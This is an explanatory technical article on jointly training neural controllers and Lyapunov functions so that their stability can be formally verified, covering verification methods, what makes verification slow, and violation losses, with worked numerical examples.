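# Making neural controllers easier to verify when they are trained jointly with a Lyapunov function

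## What must be proved about a neural controller and its Lyapunov function?

A neural controller is a neural network that maps the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, to a control input, such as a motor torque. Such controllers often do well in simulation and on real robots, but good trials do not guarantee that the system will settle at its target from every starting state. To get such a guarantee, control engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an idea Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. This is a scalar function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that decreases along every trajectory of the controlled system, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum until it hangs still.

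A Lyapunov function V for a neural controller is hard to find by hand, so researchers commonly represent V as a second network and optimise the weights of both together, which is called joint training. Training does not prove that V meets the required conditions, so a separate program, the verifier, must then check them over a continuum of states. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, report that this took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 8.9 hours for a planar quadrotor that steers by a simulated lidar sensor. Because the controller's weights can still change during joint training, one can try to choose weights that make verification faster.

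### Stability and the Lyapunov conditions

In discrete time, a system moves in steps from its current state x to the next state x⁺ = f(x, u), where u is the input. A controller π sets the input to u = π(x), so the next state depends only on x. In continuous time, f gives the state's velocity instead, so ẋ = f(x, π(x)). An equilibrium x* is a state where the controlled system remains if it starts there.

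Yang and colleagues use an example simple enough to work by hand. A point moves in the plane according to x⁺ = x + 0.1u, where the input u acts as a velocity and 0.1 is the time step. The controller u = −x gives x⁺ = 0.9x, so each step moves the point a tenth of the way to the equilibrium at the origin. After 44 steps, less than a hundredth of the original distance remains.

"Settling" has an exact meaning. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, call an equilibrium asymptotically stable if trajectories can be kept as close to it as one likes by starting them close enough, and if those that start close enough also converge to it. They prove that an equilibrium has this property when a continuous function V satisfies three conditions on a region around it:

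- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- V(x⁺) < V(x) at every other state.

The last of these is the decrease condition, which implies by contradiction that the state converges to the equilibrium. Along a trajectory that remains in the region, V keeps falling but cannot pass below zero, so its values approach some limit c. Suppose c were positive. The trajectory would then keep a minimum distance from the equilibrium. On the closed and bounded set of states in the region at least that far away, the drop V(x) − V(x⁺) is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. V would therefore lose at least γ at every step and eventually fall below c, which is impossible. So c is zero, and the state converges.

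Most work on neural controllers in discrete time uses a slightly stronger condition, V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. V then shrinks at least geometrically, which guarantees a minimum rate of convergence. In the example, let V(x) = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance to the origin. Since x⁺ = 0.9x, V(x⁺) = 0.81V(x), so the condition holds for κ = 0.1 and for any other positive κ up to 0.19.

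In continuous time, the derivative of V along the motion, ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)), replaces the drop and must be negative. For the continuous version of the example, ẋ = −x, the derivative is −2V(x). V now needs a gradient, which restricts the choice of network. Many networks consist of linear layers with ReLU units between them. A ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear and has no gradient at the kinks where the pieces meet. In discrete time V only has to be continuous, so a ReLU network qualifies. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) point out in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that it is important to use smooth units such as tanh in continuous time.

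Designers can often guarantee the first two conditions before training starts. Yang and colleagues write V as the sum of |φ(x) − φ(x*)|, where φ is a network, and a weighted 1-norm of x − x* that is positive away from the equilibrium x*. V is therefore zero at x* and positive elsewhere, whatever the weights of φ. They build the controller similarly, so it always returns the equilibrium input at x*. The verifier must still check the decrease condition and another requirement that is easier to overlook.

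### Why the trajectory must also stay in the box

The proof above assumed that the trajectory remains in the region, but the three conditions don't ensure this. Verifiers check conditions over a region of interest B, usually a box with one interval for each coordinate of the state. The choice of a box is partly forced, because the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as its domain, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

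Let B be the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, and suppose V decreases at every state in it. This does not guarantee that every trajectory from B converges, because a trajectory can leave B while V is decreasing. With u = −x, every trajectory from B does converge. But suppose a different controller applied the input (3, −9) at the state (0.9, 0.9). The next state would be (1.2, 0). V would fall from 1.62 to 1.44, which is more than the required tenth, but the new state would be outside B, where the decrease has not been verified. From there V may rise, and the state may never return to B. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, warn for this reason that a verified box is not itself a region of attraction.

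The repair uses a sublevel set, the states where V is below a threshold ρ. Let S be the part of that set inside the box. The property to verify, in the compact form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, give it, is this:

for every x in B, if V(x) < ρ, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B.

The successor of any state in S lies in the box, by the last clause, and V is still below ρ there because it has not risen. The successor is therefore also in S. The same argument applies to every later state, so checking single steps covers all future times, and the verifier never has to simulate a trajectory. V shrinks by at least the factor 1 − κ at each step, so the state converges and S is a certified region of attraction. The true region may be larger; in the example it is the whole plane.

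The argument needs both the decrease condition, which keeps V from rising above the threshold along a trajectory, and the box clause, which keeps the trajectory from leaving through a side of the box where V is low.

Earlier methods used a more conservative ρ. Dai and colleagues verify the decrease condition over the whole box, then set ρ to the smallest value of V on the box's edge, which gives the largest sublevel set that fits inside. In the example, ρ is 1 and the certified region is a disc of radius 1, which covers about 79 percent of the square. Under the property above, ρ can be any number greater than 2, the value of V at the corners, and S is the full square, since 0.9x never leaves it. The earlier method also requires V to decrease at states outside the region it certifies. Yang and colleagues found that, when training on a planar quadrotor, a gradient search could always find violations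 of this stricter condition.

Yang and colleagues also note that, in discrete time, the sublevel set returned by the older method need not be invariant. A neural V may fall below ρ again outside the box, and a single step can land there without touching the edge. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) prevent this by bounding how far beyond the box one step can reach and setting ρ below the smallest value of V over that whole outer band. In continuous time, a trajectory must cross the edge to leave the box, so checking the edge is enough. Li and colleagues require that the velocity not point outward wherever the sublevel set meets the edge. For ẋ = −x, this condition holds on the side x₁ = 1 because the first component of the velocity there is −1.

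A pair can also satisfy the property and still be useless. Shi and colleagues observe that training can drive V up until V is below ρ at almost no state, which leaves almost nothing to check. For instance, multiplying the example's V by 1,000 while keeping ρ = 1 gives a certified disc with a radius of about 0.03. How useful a successful verification is therefore depends on the size of the region it certifies.

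### Fixed controllers and joint training

The property concerns a pair, π and V, and earlier papers differ in which of the two they train. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018), Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause take the controlled system as given and train a network V to fit the shape of its largest safe region. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues assume a Lyapunov function and adjust the controller so that a larger sublevel set passes the check. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao train both together, though their controllers were almost always linear. Dai and colleagues then trained networks for both.

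A weak controller in the running example shows why it helps to be able to change the controller as well as V. With u = −0.2x the state still converges, but slowly, since x⁺ = 0.98x. The quadratic V shrinks only by the factor 0.9604 per step, so it fails the condition for κ = 0.1 at every state except the origin. If the controller and κ are fixed, V has to change. The sixth power of the distance would satisfy the condition, because 0.98⁶ is about 0.886, but it is steeper and harder to bound. If the controller can change, raising its gain from 0.2 to 1 lets the quadratic V satisfy the condition with a margin. Joint training makes this kind of trade-off across thousands of weights.

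Sum-of-squares programming, an older method, searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions by convex optimisation. Dawson and colleagues explain that the problem becomes nonconvex when the controller and V are both unknown, which gave older methods a reason to avoid solving for them jointly. Training neural networks by gradient descent is already nonconvex, so joint training doesn't give up convexity. But the controller can't always be chosen only to make the proof easier. Dawson and colleagues also describe cases in which it should imitate an expert controller or collect a reward, and the training loss must then account for that aim too.

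### The counterexample-guided loop

Nearly all these systems use some version of the same training loop. A learner adjusts the weights of the controller and V by gradient descent on a violation loss, which is positive at states where a Lyapunov condition fails. A falsifier then searches the region of interest for such states and adds any it finds to the training set. These two steps repeat until the falsifier finds none. Finally, a sound verifier checks whether the conditions hold throughout the region.

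The designs differ mainly in how often they run the slow verification step. Chang and colleagues use a solver as the falsifier, and its failure to find a counterexample is a proof, so the loop ends with a verified pair. Dai and colleagues also run an exact solver in every round, and it returns the worst violation in the box along with others found during the search. Wu and colleagues search first with a faster method, projected gradient descent, which starts from random states, moves each one in the direction that worsens the violation, and clips it back into the box if it leaves. They run the exact solver only after a batch of these rounds, and the loop keeps the solver's counterexamples permanently. When they removed the gradient search and used the exact solver throughout, the average time on the pendulum rose from about 8 seconds to more than 300, and the success rate fell from 100 to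 80 percent. Yang and colleagues use only gradient search during training and run the verifier only afterwards.

This last arrangement is fast, but the learner receives only violations at individual states and no signal about how hard verification will be. It can therefore produce a controller and Lyapunov function that are correct but very slow to verify. This is Shi and colleagues' main objection to counterexample-guided training.

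### Why a sampled test is no proof

A verifier is needed even when neither random sampling nor gradient search finds a violation, because both can miss one. Suppose the controller in the example follows u = −x everywhere except in one square of side 0.02, where it pushes the point outward. That square covers one ten-thousandth of the box, so ten thousand states drawn uniformly at random miss it with a probability of about 37 percent. In six dimensions, a flaw of the same width would take up one part in a trillion. Gradient search does better when the violation measure rises gradually towards the flaw, but a narrow spike may give it no gradient to follow from outside. Dawson and colleagues describe zero loss on the samples as only statistical evidence that V is valid. Wu and colleagues say that training on a fixed set of random samples fails to produce Lyapunov functions that pass verification.

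A proof has to cover the states between the samples. The literature on joint training does this in four main ways.

### Four ways to check every state

An SMT solver decides whether any real numbers satisfy a logical formula. Chang and colleagues use the solver dReal to search for a violation of the Lyapunov conditions, meaning a state in the domain, outside a tiny ball around the equilibrium, at which V is not positive or its derivative is not negative. If dReal finds that no such state exists, the conditions hold. In the running example, a violation would require 0.81V(x) to exceed 0.9V(x), which is impossible. dReal works to a small numerical tolerance, so a counterexample it reports may be spurious, but a result of "no solution" is reliable. A spurious counterexample is added to the training states. The method accepts tanh, sines and other smooth functions, but the underlying problem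 is NP-hard, and Wu and colleagues found that such solvers scaled poorly in their discrete-time setting.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) makes use of the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Suppose the input y of a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. Four linear inequalities and a variable β that is either 0 or 1 then describe its output w exactly: w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ hβ and w ≤ y − l(1 − β). Setting β = 1 forces w = y, and β = 0 forces w = 0. Dai and colleagues encode the controller, V and the dynamics in this way and use a solver to find the largest violation in the box; a maximum of zero proves that there is none. Everything in the problem must be piecewise linear, so V could be |x₁| + |x₂| but not the quadratic of the example. Real dynamics are rarely piecewise linear, so Dai and colleagues replace them with a trained network, and their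 proof applies to that network's approximation of the robot. Wu and colleagues keep the true dynamics and bound them between linear functions on small pieces of the box, splitting a piece further when the solver returns a state that isn't a real counterexample.

Bound propagation starts with an approximation. It passes intervals or linear functions through the computation layer by layer to get a certified bound, which is a provable limit on the violation everywhere in a box. If the bound rules out a violation, that box is verified. If it does not, there may be a real violation or the bound may just be too loose, so branch-and-bound splits the box and tries again on the parts, where the bounds are usually tighter. The tool α,β-CROWN handles tens of thousands of these parts at once on a graphics processor, but it can run out of time and return "unknown", which is neither a proof nor a counterexample.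 Li and colleagues judge that SMT and MILP methods scale poorly by comparison. They are developers of α,β-CROWN, but Wu and colleagues' experience with dReal is consistent with their judgment.

The last method checks sampled states and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the states between them. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a difference between two inputs. If the change in V over one step has Lipschitz constant L, and every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, then the change at any state differs from the change at a nearby grid point by at most Lτ. So it suffices that V falls by more than Lτ at every grid point in the sublevel set. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a theorem of this form. Their guarantee holds with high probability because they learn part of the dynamics from noisy data, but the same reasoning gives an ordinary proof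 when the dynamics are known. In the running example, V falls by 0.19 times the squared distance to the origin, which is less than Lτ close to the equilibrium. However fine the grid, some small neighbourhood of the equilibrium therefore fails the test and needs separate treatment.

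## What makes one controller slower to verify than another?

Two controllers can steer a system equally well and still differ by hours in how long they take to verify. With branch-and-bound, the running time is roughly the number of boxes the verifier has to bound, times the time per box, divided by the number of boxes it handles in parallel. The number of boxes varies most. It depends on the dimension of the state and on two further quantities:

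- the decrease margin, which is how far V falls beyond what the decrease condition requires;
- the bound looseness, which is the gap between the certified bound on the violation in a box and the true worst value there.

The verifier can settle a box once the looseness is smaller than the smallest margin in it. Until then it keeps splitting the box, which shrinks the looseness but does not change the margin at any state.

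### Interval bounds

The simplest certified bounds come from interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, applied to image classifiers. The method keeps one interval for each unit, with a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer, which computes Wz + b from its input z, changes them like this:

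new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r.

Here |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. A weight of −3 widens the output's interval as much as a weight of 3 does, because each input may lie at either end of its interval. ReLU and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so the method applies them to both ends of the interval. The whole method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

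A one-coordinate version of the running example shows how many boxes this takes. It has x⁺ = x + 0.1u, u = −x and V(x) = |x|. The task is to prove that V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x from 0.1 to 1. This is true because x⁺ = 0.9x, so V falls by 0.1x.

For a box from a to b, with centre c and radius r, the controller's output has centre −c and radius r. The next state has the correct centre, 0.9c, but its radius is 1.1r instead of 0.9r, because the interval rule adds the radii of x and 0.1u even though 0.1u always cancels part of x. The upper bound on V(x⁺) is then 0.9c + 1.1r = b − 0.1a. The smallest value of V(x) in the box is a, so the proof succeeds only if b − 0.1a < a, or b < 1.1a.

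Each box must therefore be narrower than a tenth of its lower end. Starting from 0.1, the first 24 boxes reach only about 0.985, so covering the range takes 25. In the cost model, the looseness in each box is its width, b − a, and the smallest margin is 0.1a.

### The same controller with 117 boxes

Now add two terms that cancel:

u = −x + 40·ReLU(x) − 40·ReLU(x).

The controller still returns −x at every state, so every trajectory is unchanged. But if the network computes the two new terms in separate units, interval propagation bounds them separately. The radius of u becomes (1 + 40 + 40)r = 81r, and the radius of x⁺ becomes r + 8.1r = 9.1r. The upper bound on V(x⁺) is now 5b − 4.1a, so the proof requires b < 1.02a, and covering the range takes 117 boxes. The margin is unchanged, but the looseness has grown from b − a to 5(b − a).

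*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem. Its smallest example is 2x − x for x between 0 and 1, where interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 2 although the true range is 0 to 1. No engineer would write the padded controller above, but counterexample-guided training treats it the same as the plain one and does nothing to discourage milder versions of it.

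A controller can also be slow to verify because it is weak. With u = −0.2x, the interval proof again needs b < 1.02a and takes 117 boxes. The looseness is back to b − a, but the margin is a fifth of what it was, which has the same effect on the box count as making the looseness five times larger. A stronger controller, u = −2x, needs only b < 1.2a, which takes 13 boxes.

Requiring faster convergence also reduces the margin. If V must shrink by at least 5 percent per step, verifying the original controller takes 48 boxes instead of 25. If V must shrink by the 10 percent that this controller achieves, no margin is left, and intervals cannot prove the condition on any box, however small.

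### Linear bound propagation

Carrying formulas in x instead of plain numbers avoids much of this. In the example of 2x − x, Wang and colleagues keep the expressions 2x and −x and add them to get x, whose range is exact. Their tool, ReluVal, goes back to plain numbers at some units, called unstable ReLUs, whose input may be positive or negative within the box. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, instead bound each unit's output between two straight lines and keep using formulas. Their method, CROWN, is the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

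Suppose the input y of a ReLU lies between l and h. If l ≥ 0, the output equals y, and if h ≤ 0, it is zero. In both cases the ReLU is stable and the formula is exact. If l is negative and h is positive, the output w satisfies

αy ≤ w ≤ h(y − l)/(h − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. It is furthest from the true output at y = 0, where the gap is −lh/(h − l), or 0.5 if y ranges from −1 to 1. The verifier is free to pick α separately for each unit. With this freedom, Zhang and colleagues improved the certified bounds by up to 26 percent over an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope.

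The propagation then runs backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. For an upper bound, replace each unit that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. Each line is a formula in that unit's input y, which is itself a linear function of the layer before. Substitute it and collect the terms.
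4. Repeat until only the state x remains.

The result is a linear function of x that lies above the output throughout the box. Its maximum over the box is at a corner, so the verifier can calculate it directly without a search. The cancellations happen in the third step, which combines terms in the same variable. Li and colleagues say the procedure takes about as long as one gradient calculation.

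For a Lyapunov proof, the verifier treats V(x⁺) − V(x) as one network, including the system's physics, so sines and products need linear bounds too. Li and colleagues use tangents and secants for sines. For a product of two variables, they use planes whose gap from the true surface is at most the product of the widths of the two variables' ranges, so halving both widths cuts the gap to a quarter.

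For x between 0.1 and 1, both ReLUs added to the padded controller are stable, so each equals x. Collecting terms gives u = −x + 40x − 40x = −x and x⁺ = 0.9x. The change in V is −0.1x, which is at most −0.01 over the whole range. One box is enough to verify this controller with or without the padding, and one box is also enough for the weak controller u = −0.2x.

Linear bounds lose this advantage when the ReLUs are unstable. When x ranges from −1 to 1, the bound uses the upper line for the unit with weight +40 and the lower line for the unit with weight −40, and these don't cancel. The true maximum of the padded controller's output is 1, but the best linear bound is 20 and the interval bound is 41. Splitting at x = 0 fixes this because both ReLUs are stable on each side. Splitting a box can therefore help both by narrowing the ranges and by making ReLUs stable.

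The lines depend on l and h, so the verifier needs bounds on every hidden unit before it can start. The tightest common method runs the backward procedure for each hidden unit in turn. Shi and colleagues have to compute bounds at every training step, so they use intervals, which take less computation, for the hidden layers and linear propagation for the rest. This brings back some of the looseness. If the padded example takes the range of x⁺ from intervals, that range runs from −3.6 to 4.59 and V's absolute value is no longer stable. Verification then fails with one box but succeeds with 12.

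### Where the boxes multiply

The box counts of 25 and 117 assume perfectly placed cuts. A real verifier usually cuts boxes in half, so some of its boxes are smaller than they need to be. Halving from the full range takes 35 boxes for the plain controller and 165 for the padded one. Since the verifier also bounds each larger box before cutting it, it computes 69 and 329 bounds in total.

The margin shrinks to zero at the equilibrium. In the example the margin is 0.1x, so the interval method needs about 24 more boxes each time x gets ten times closer to zero, and no finite number of boxes reaches zero. For this reason, Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN to favour splits at the equilibrium. Li and colleagues allow a small numerical tolerance near the equilibrium in discrete time and leave out a small neighbourhood around it in continuous time. States far from the equilibrium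 can be quick to verify, because for a box wholly outside the sublevel set the verifier only has to show that V is at least ρ.

Loose bounds slow verification more in higher dimensions. Wang and colleagues show that cutting every input range into N equal parts reduces the interval method's overestimate to at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box and L is a Lipschitz constant. In d dimensions this takes N^d boxes. With uniform cuts, compensating for a bound that is five times looser therefore takes 5 times as many boxes in one dimension, 25 times as many in two and 15,625 times as many in six. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) also describes input splitting as becoming drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows.

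A controller with a low Lipschitz constant can still be slow to verify if its weights are badly arranged. Wang and colleagues plausibly conclude that networks with low Lipschitz constants should need fewer splits, but the L in their formula comes from the interval calculation, not from the function itself. The padded controller, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet interval propagation magnifies the width of its input by a factor of 81.

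Shi and colleagues counted the boxes that α,β-CROWN visited for their own trained controllers:

| System | State dimension | Boxes visited |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 12 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 14,196 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 17,940 |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 60,079 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 154 million |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 2.7 billion |

The lowest figure understates the work involved, since training had already cut the pendulum's region into 68,686 boxes and nearly all of them needed no further splitting. The systems and regions also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Path tracking needed more boxes than the cart-pole despite having half as many state variables. The two pendulums are the best comparison, because they have the same dynamics and region of interest and similarly sized certified regions. With the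 weaker motor, training left 2.3 million boxes instead of 68,686, and verification then visited another 14,196 instead of 12. A smaller decrease margin is the likely reason, though the two controllers were also trained separately.

More boxes don't always make verification noticeably slower. The two pendulums took 1.8 and 2.2 seconds, even though one needed more boxes. Verification time also depends on the time per box. The verifier processed roughly 3 million boxes a second for the quadrotor but about 1 million for the lidar version, where it also has to pass bounds through a network that estimates the state from the sensor.

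### Choosing the cut and the bound

The choice of which side of the input box to cut can decide whether a proof succeeds. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tiny steering network with output (2x + 3y) − (x + y), where x is a distance between 4 and 6 and y is an angle between 1 and 5. The output must not exceed 20. Its true range is 6 to 16, but interval arithmetic gives 0 to 22. Halving the range of y narrows this to 2 to 20, which proves the property, while halving the range of x gives only 1 to 21. ReluVal cuts the input with the largest product of width and influence on the output, which here is y. α,β-CROWN can apply the same rule, using the coefficients of its linear bound to measure influence. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule to cutting the longest side, although it isn't always better.

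Tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes but can take longer to compute. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, measured this trade-off on a model of a wheeled vehicle whose dynamics multiply speed by the sine and cosine of the heading. Their tool, CLIPPER, encloses each product as a single function. Breaking the products into simpler operations and bounding those gave a set of reachable states 3.3 times smaller in volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. They made this comparison without any splitting, so it doesn't show which method completes a proof faster.

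*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes interval bounds as often useless on large regions and, for smooth networks, builds tighter ones from Taylor expansions and a limit on the second derivatives. The error of a first-order Taylor expansion shrinks with the square of the box's width, while the error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the width. If the margin falls to a quarter of its size, interval bounds need boxes a quarter as wide, but Taylor bounds need boxes only half as wide. In six dimensions, that means 4,096 times as many boxes with interval bounds and 64 times as many with Taylor bounds.

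### Costs of the other methods

A MILP solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU, so k of them give up to 2^k combinations, and in the worst case the solver has to work through them all. Gowal and colleagues call the number of these variables the critical bottleneck. Stable ReLUs need no variable, so the padding adds almost no work for a MILP solver when x is between 0.1 and 1. Loose bounds can still slow the solver indirectly, by making a stable ReLU look unstable and so adding an unnecessary variable.

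How long an SMT solver takes depends on the size of the formula and on how deeply its functions are nested. The decrease condition applies V to the dynamics, which contain the controller, so every layer added to the controller deepens the whole expression. Yang and colleagues say this nesting is why work with SMT solvers produced only simple controllers.

Verification can be slow even with a solver built for ReLU networks. Zhang and colleagues cite several hours for a single query to one such solver, Reluplex, on a network with 300 neurons. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, and it proved within 4 hours a property on which Reluplex had timed out after 5 days. Those networks have only five inputs, which suits ReluVal because it splits the input box.

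A grid check needs more points as the Lipschitz constant rises or the margin falls, and the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. Padding the controller makes no difference if the check uses the true constant, but it requires a much finer grid if the constant is calculated by multiplying the sizes of the weights.

### One controller, several verifiers

How hard a controller is to verify depends on both the network and the verifier. Verifying the padded controller takes 117 boxes with one kind of bound and one box with another. Published timings of the same controller under different tools also support this.

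Yang and colleagues took controllers and Lyapunov functions trained with the code of Wu and colleagues, and verified them both with α,β-CROWN and with the MILP-based verifier that Wu and colleagues had designed for them:

| System | MILP-based verifier | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path tracking | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 448 s | 129 s |
| Planar take-off and landing aircraft | 1,935 s | 217 s |

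On the pendulum, α,β-CROWN spent most of its time starting up, so its slower time there means little. The ninefold gap on the aircraft is more informative, although neither run is a full proof, because the original code skipped parts of the region and Yang and colleagues checked only the parts that code had checked, to keep the comparison fair.

The ranking of tools by speed can also reverse from one controller to another. Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on a different task, proving that a system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. On the wheeled vehicle, CORA took 13 seconds, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, two MILP-based tools took about 1 and 4.5 hours, and the other two returned no result. On a controller for the attitude of a rigid body, CLIPPER took 3.5 seconds and CORA returned no result. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CLIPPER was slower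 than CORA on the vehicle because it returns its sets of states as boxes, which fit badly when the set rotates as the vehicle turns. They suggest that CORA returned no result on the rigid body because it uses more flexible shapes, which require more computation as the state dimension and the size of the network grow.

Training can strengthen this dependence on the verifier. Gowal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which networks trained on one verification method's bounds were easy to verify only with that method. To compare their networks fairly, they checked all of them with an exact MILP solver, limited to ten minutes per image. They counted an image as a failure if neither that solver nor a simpler fallback could settle it.

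## Which loss on Lyapunov violations yields a pair that can be verified?

Gradient descent minimizes a single number, so joint training first turns the Lyapunov conditions into a violation loss. The choice of loss determines the states at which the Lyapunov function V must decrease. If these include states that no controller can bring back to the target, the loss never reaches zero. If the loss covers too few states, the pair may pass verification but certify a region too small to be useful.

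### The Lyapunov risk

Chang and colleagues work in continuous time and call their loss the Lyapunov risk. Write V̇(x) for ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)), the rate at which V changes along the motion. The risk is

the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) over the sampled states, plus V(0)².

The first term is positive where V is negative, and the second where V is rising. The third is positive if V is not zero at the equilibrium, which is at the origin. The loss needs all three terms because V is an ordinary tanh network, whose architecture guarantees none of the conditions.

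Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does a network that returns zero everywhere, since its output is never negative and never rises. The loss terms allow equality where the Lyapunov conditions require strict inequality. The solver dReal would reject that network because it searches for states where V ≤ 0, but adding those states to the training set would not help because their loss is already zero.

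Chang and colleagues started their controller, which was almost always linear, from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that computes the best linear feedback for a linear approximation of the dynamics near the target. They found it hard to learn good controllers from random weights, although V could start from random weights. The falsifier, dReal, took only about 2 percent of the total running time for a pendulum and 7 percent for a two-link robot, so calling it in every round was practical for a linear controller and a small V.

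To enlarge the certified region, Chang and colleagues add the average of ‖x‖ − αV(x) to the risk, where ‖x‖ is the distance to the origin and α is a tunable constant. They aim to control how fast V rises with distance. This matters because they certify the largest level set of V that fits in the domain, and a long, thin level set reaches the edge while covering little of the domain. With V = x₁² + 100x₂² on a disc of radius 1, for instance, the largest level set that fits covers only a tenth of the disc. However, ‖x‖ does not depend on the weights, so training on the term as printed only raises V at the sampled states, without singling out any that the region should contain. Their plots still show a larger region with the term than without it.

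### A loss confined to the sublevel set

Yang and colleagues build their loss from the discrete-time property in the first section: every state in the box must either have V(x) ≥ ρ, or have a successor that lies in the box and at which V has fallen enough. They measure the two possible failures separately:

F(x) = V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)

H(x⁺) = the total distance, added up over the coordinates, by which x⁺ lies outside the box.

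F is positive when V has not fallen enough, and H is positive when the state has left the box. The remaining step is to turn the "and" and the "or" of the property into arithmetic. ReLU(F) and H are never negative, so for any positive weight c₀ the sum ReLU(F) + c₀H is zero exactly when both requirements hold. The minimum of two numbers is at most zero exactly when at least one of them is, which takes care of the "or". The loss at a state is therefore

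ReLU(min(ReLU(F(x)) + c₀H(x⁺), ρ − V(x))).

At a state outside the sublevel set, ρ − V(x) is zero or negative, so the minimum is too, and the outer ReLU returns zero. The gradient there is also zero (except possibly exactly on the border), so the controller's output at that state doesn't affect training.

The inner ReLU prevents a large fall in V from cancelling an exit from the box. In the earlier example, the controller moves the point from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.2, 0), with V the squared distance to the origin and κ = 0.1. F is then 1.44 − 0.9 × 1.62 = −0.018, and H is 0.2. Without the inner ReLU, a weight c₀ of 0.05 would give −0.018 + 0.01, which is negative, so the loss would not penalize the exit. With the inner ReLU, the loss is positive for every positive c₀ if ρ is above 1.62. If ρ is 1, the starting state is outside the sublevel set and its loss is zero.

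### When no controller can stabilise the whole box

Earlier discrete-time methods penalised a positive F at every state in the box. In Yang and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the older condition certifies only a disc, while their new condition certifies the whole square for the same pair. They also applied the new condition to pendulum and path-tracking networks that they had trained with Wu and colleagues' code, and certified larger regions without retraining.

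The older condition does more harm during training, because there may be no pair that satisfies it. Suppose a point on a line drifts away from the origin according to x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, where the input u must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 0.5, the strongest inward input, u = −0.5, only holds the point still, and beyond 0.5 the point moves outward whatever the controller does. Any continuous controller that brings states near the origin back to it must therefore hold the point still at some state between 0 and 1. V cannot decrease at that state, so the older loss can never be zero everywhere on the box from −1 to 1.

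Yang and colleagues' loss can yield a controller and Lyapunov function that can be verified. Suppose V = x², the controller applies u = −2x up to the motor's limit, κ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.2. The Lyapunov condition then holds wherever |x| is below about 0.447, and states outside that range incur no loss. The certified region covers nearly 90 percent of the range from which recovery is possible at all.

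A limit of this kind probably explains why gradient search kept finding violations of the older condition on the planar quadrotor, whose rotors have limited thrust. The search also kept finding violations on the version that steers by lidar, but training on that version with the new loss quickly reached a point where it found none. Yang and colleagues explain that the older condition requires the whole box to lie inside the true region of attraction, which need not hold for a large box in six or eight dimensions. Their comparison is good evidence for the loss itself, since they tested both formulations on the same systems. It doesn't give a speed-up factor, though, because one pair could be verified and the other could not.

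The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues also advises against the older condition, calling it typically overly conservative and likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists. A full-box loss can still be useful early in training. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which deals with controllers that adapt to a changing parameter, uses one to obtain a working controller and a candidate V. This stage ends once fewer than 1 percent of the sampled states are violations and the store of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. A second stage uses a loss restricted to a level set.

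The box still affects verification time under the new loss. Yang and colleagues note that a small box mostly filled by the certified region takes less work to verify than a large box containing a relatively small region.

### Leaving a margin

Neither loss rewards V for falling faster than required, because once F reaches zero at a state, that state adds nothing to the loss or its gradient. But verification requires a margin larger than the looseness of the verifier's bounds. A pair can therefore reach zero loss at every state and still be impossible to verify with a given kind of bound.

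In the one-coordinate example from the previous section, V falls by exactly 10 percent per step, so the loss is zero with κ = 0.1, but interval bounds have no margin. One remedy is to train with a larger κ than the verifier checks. Yang and colleagues' formulation uses the same κ for training and verification, so any margin has to come from something other than κ.

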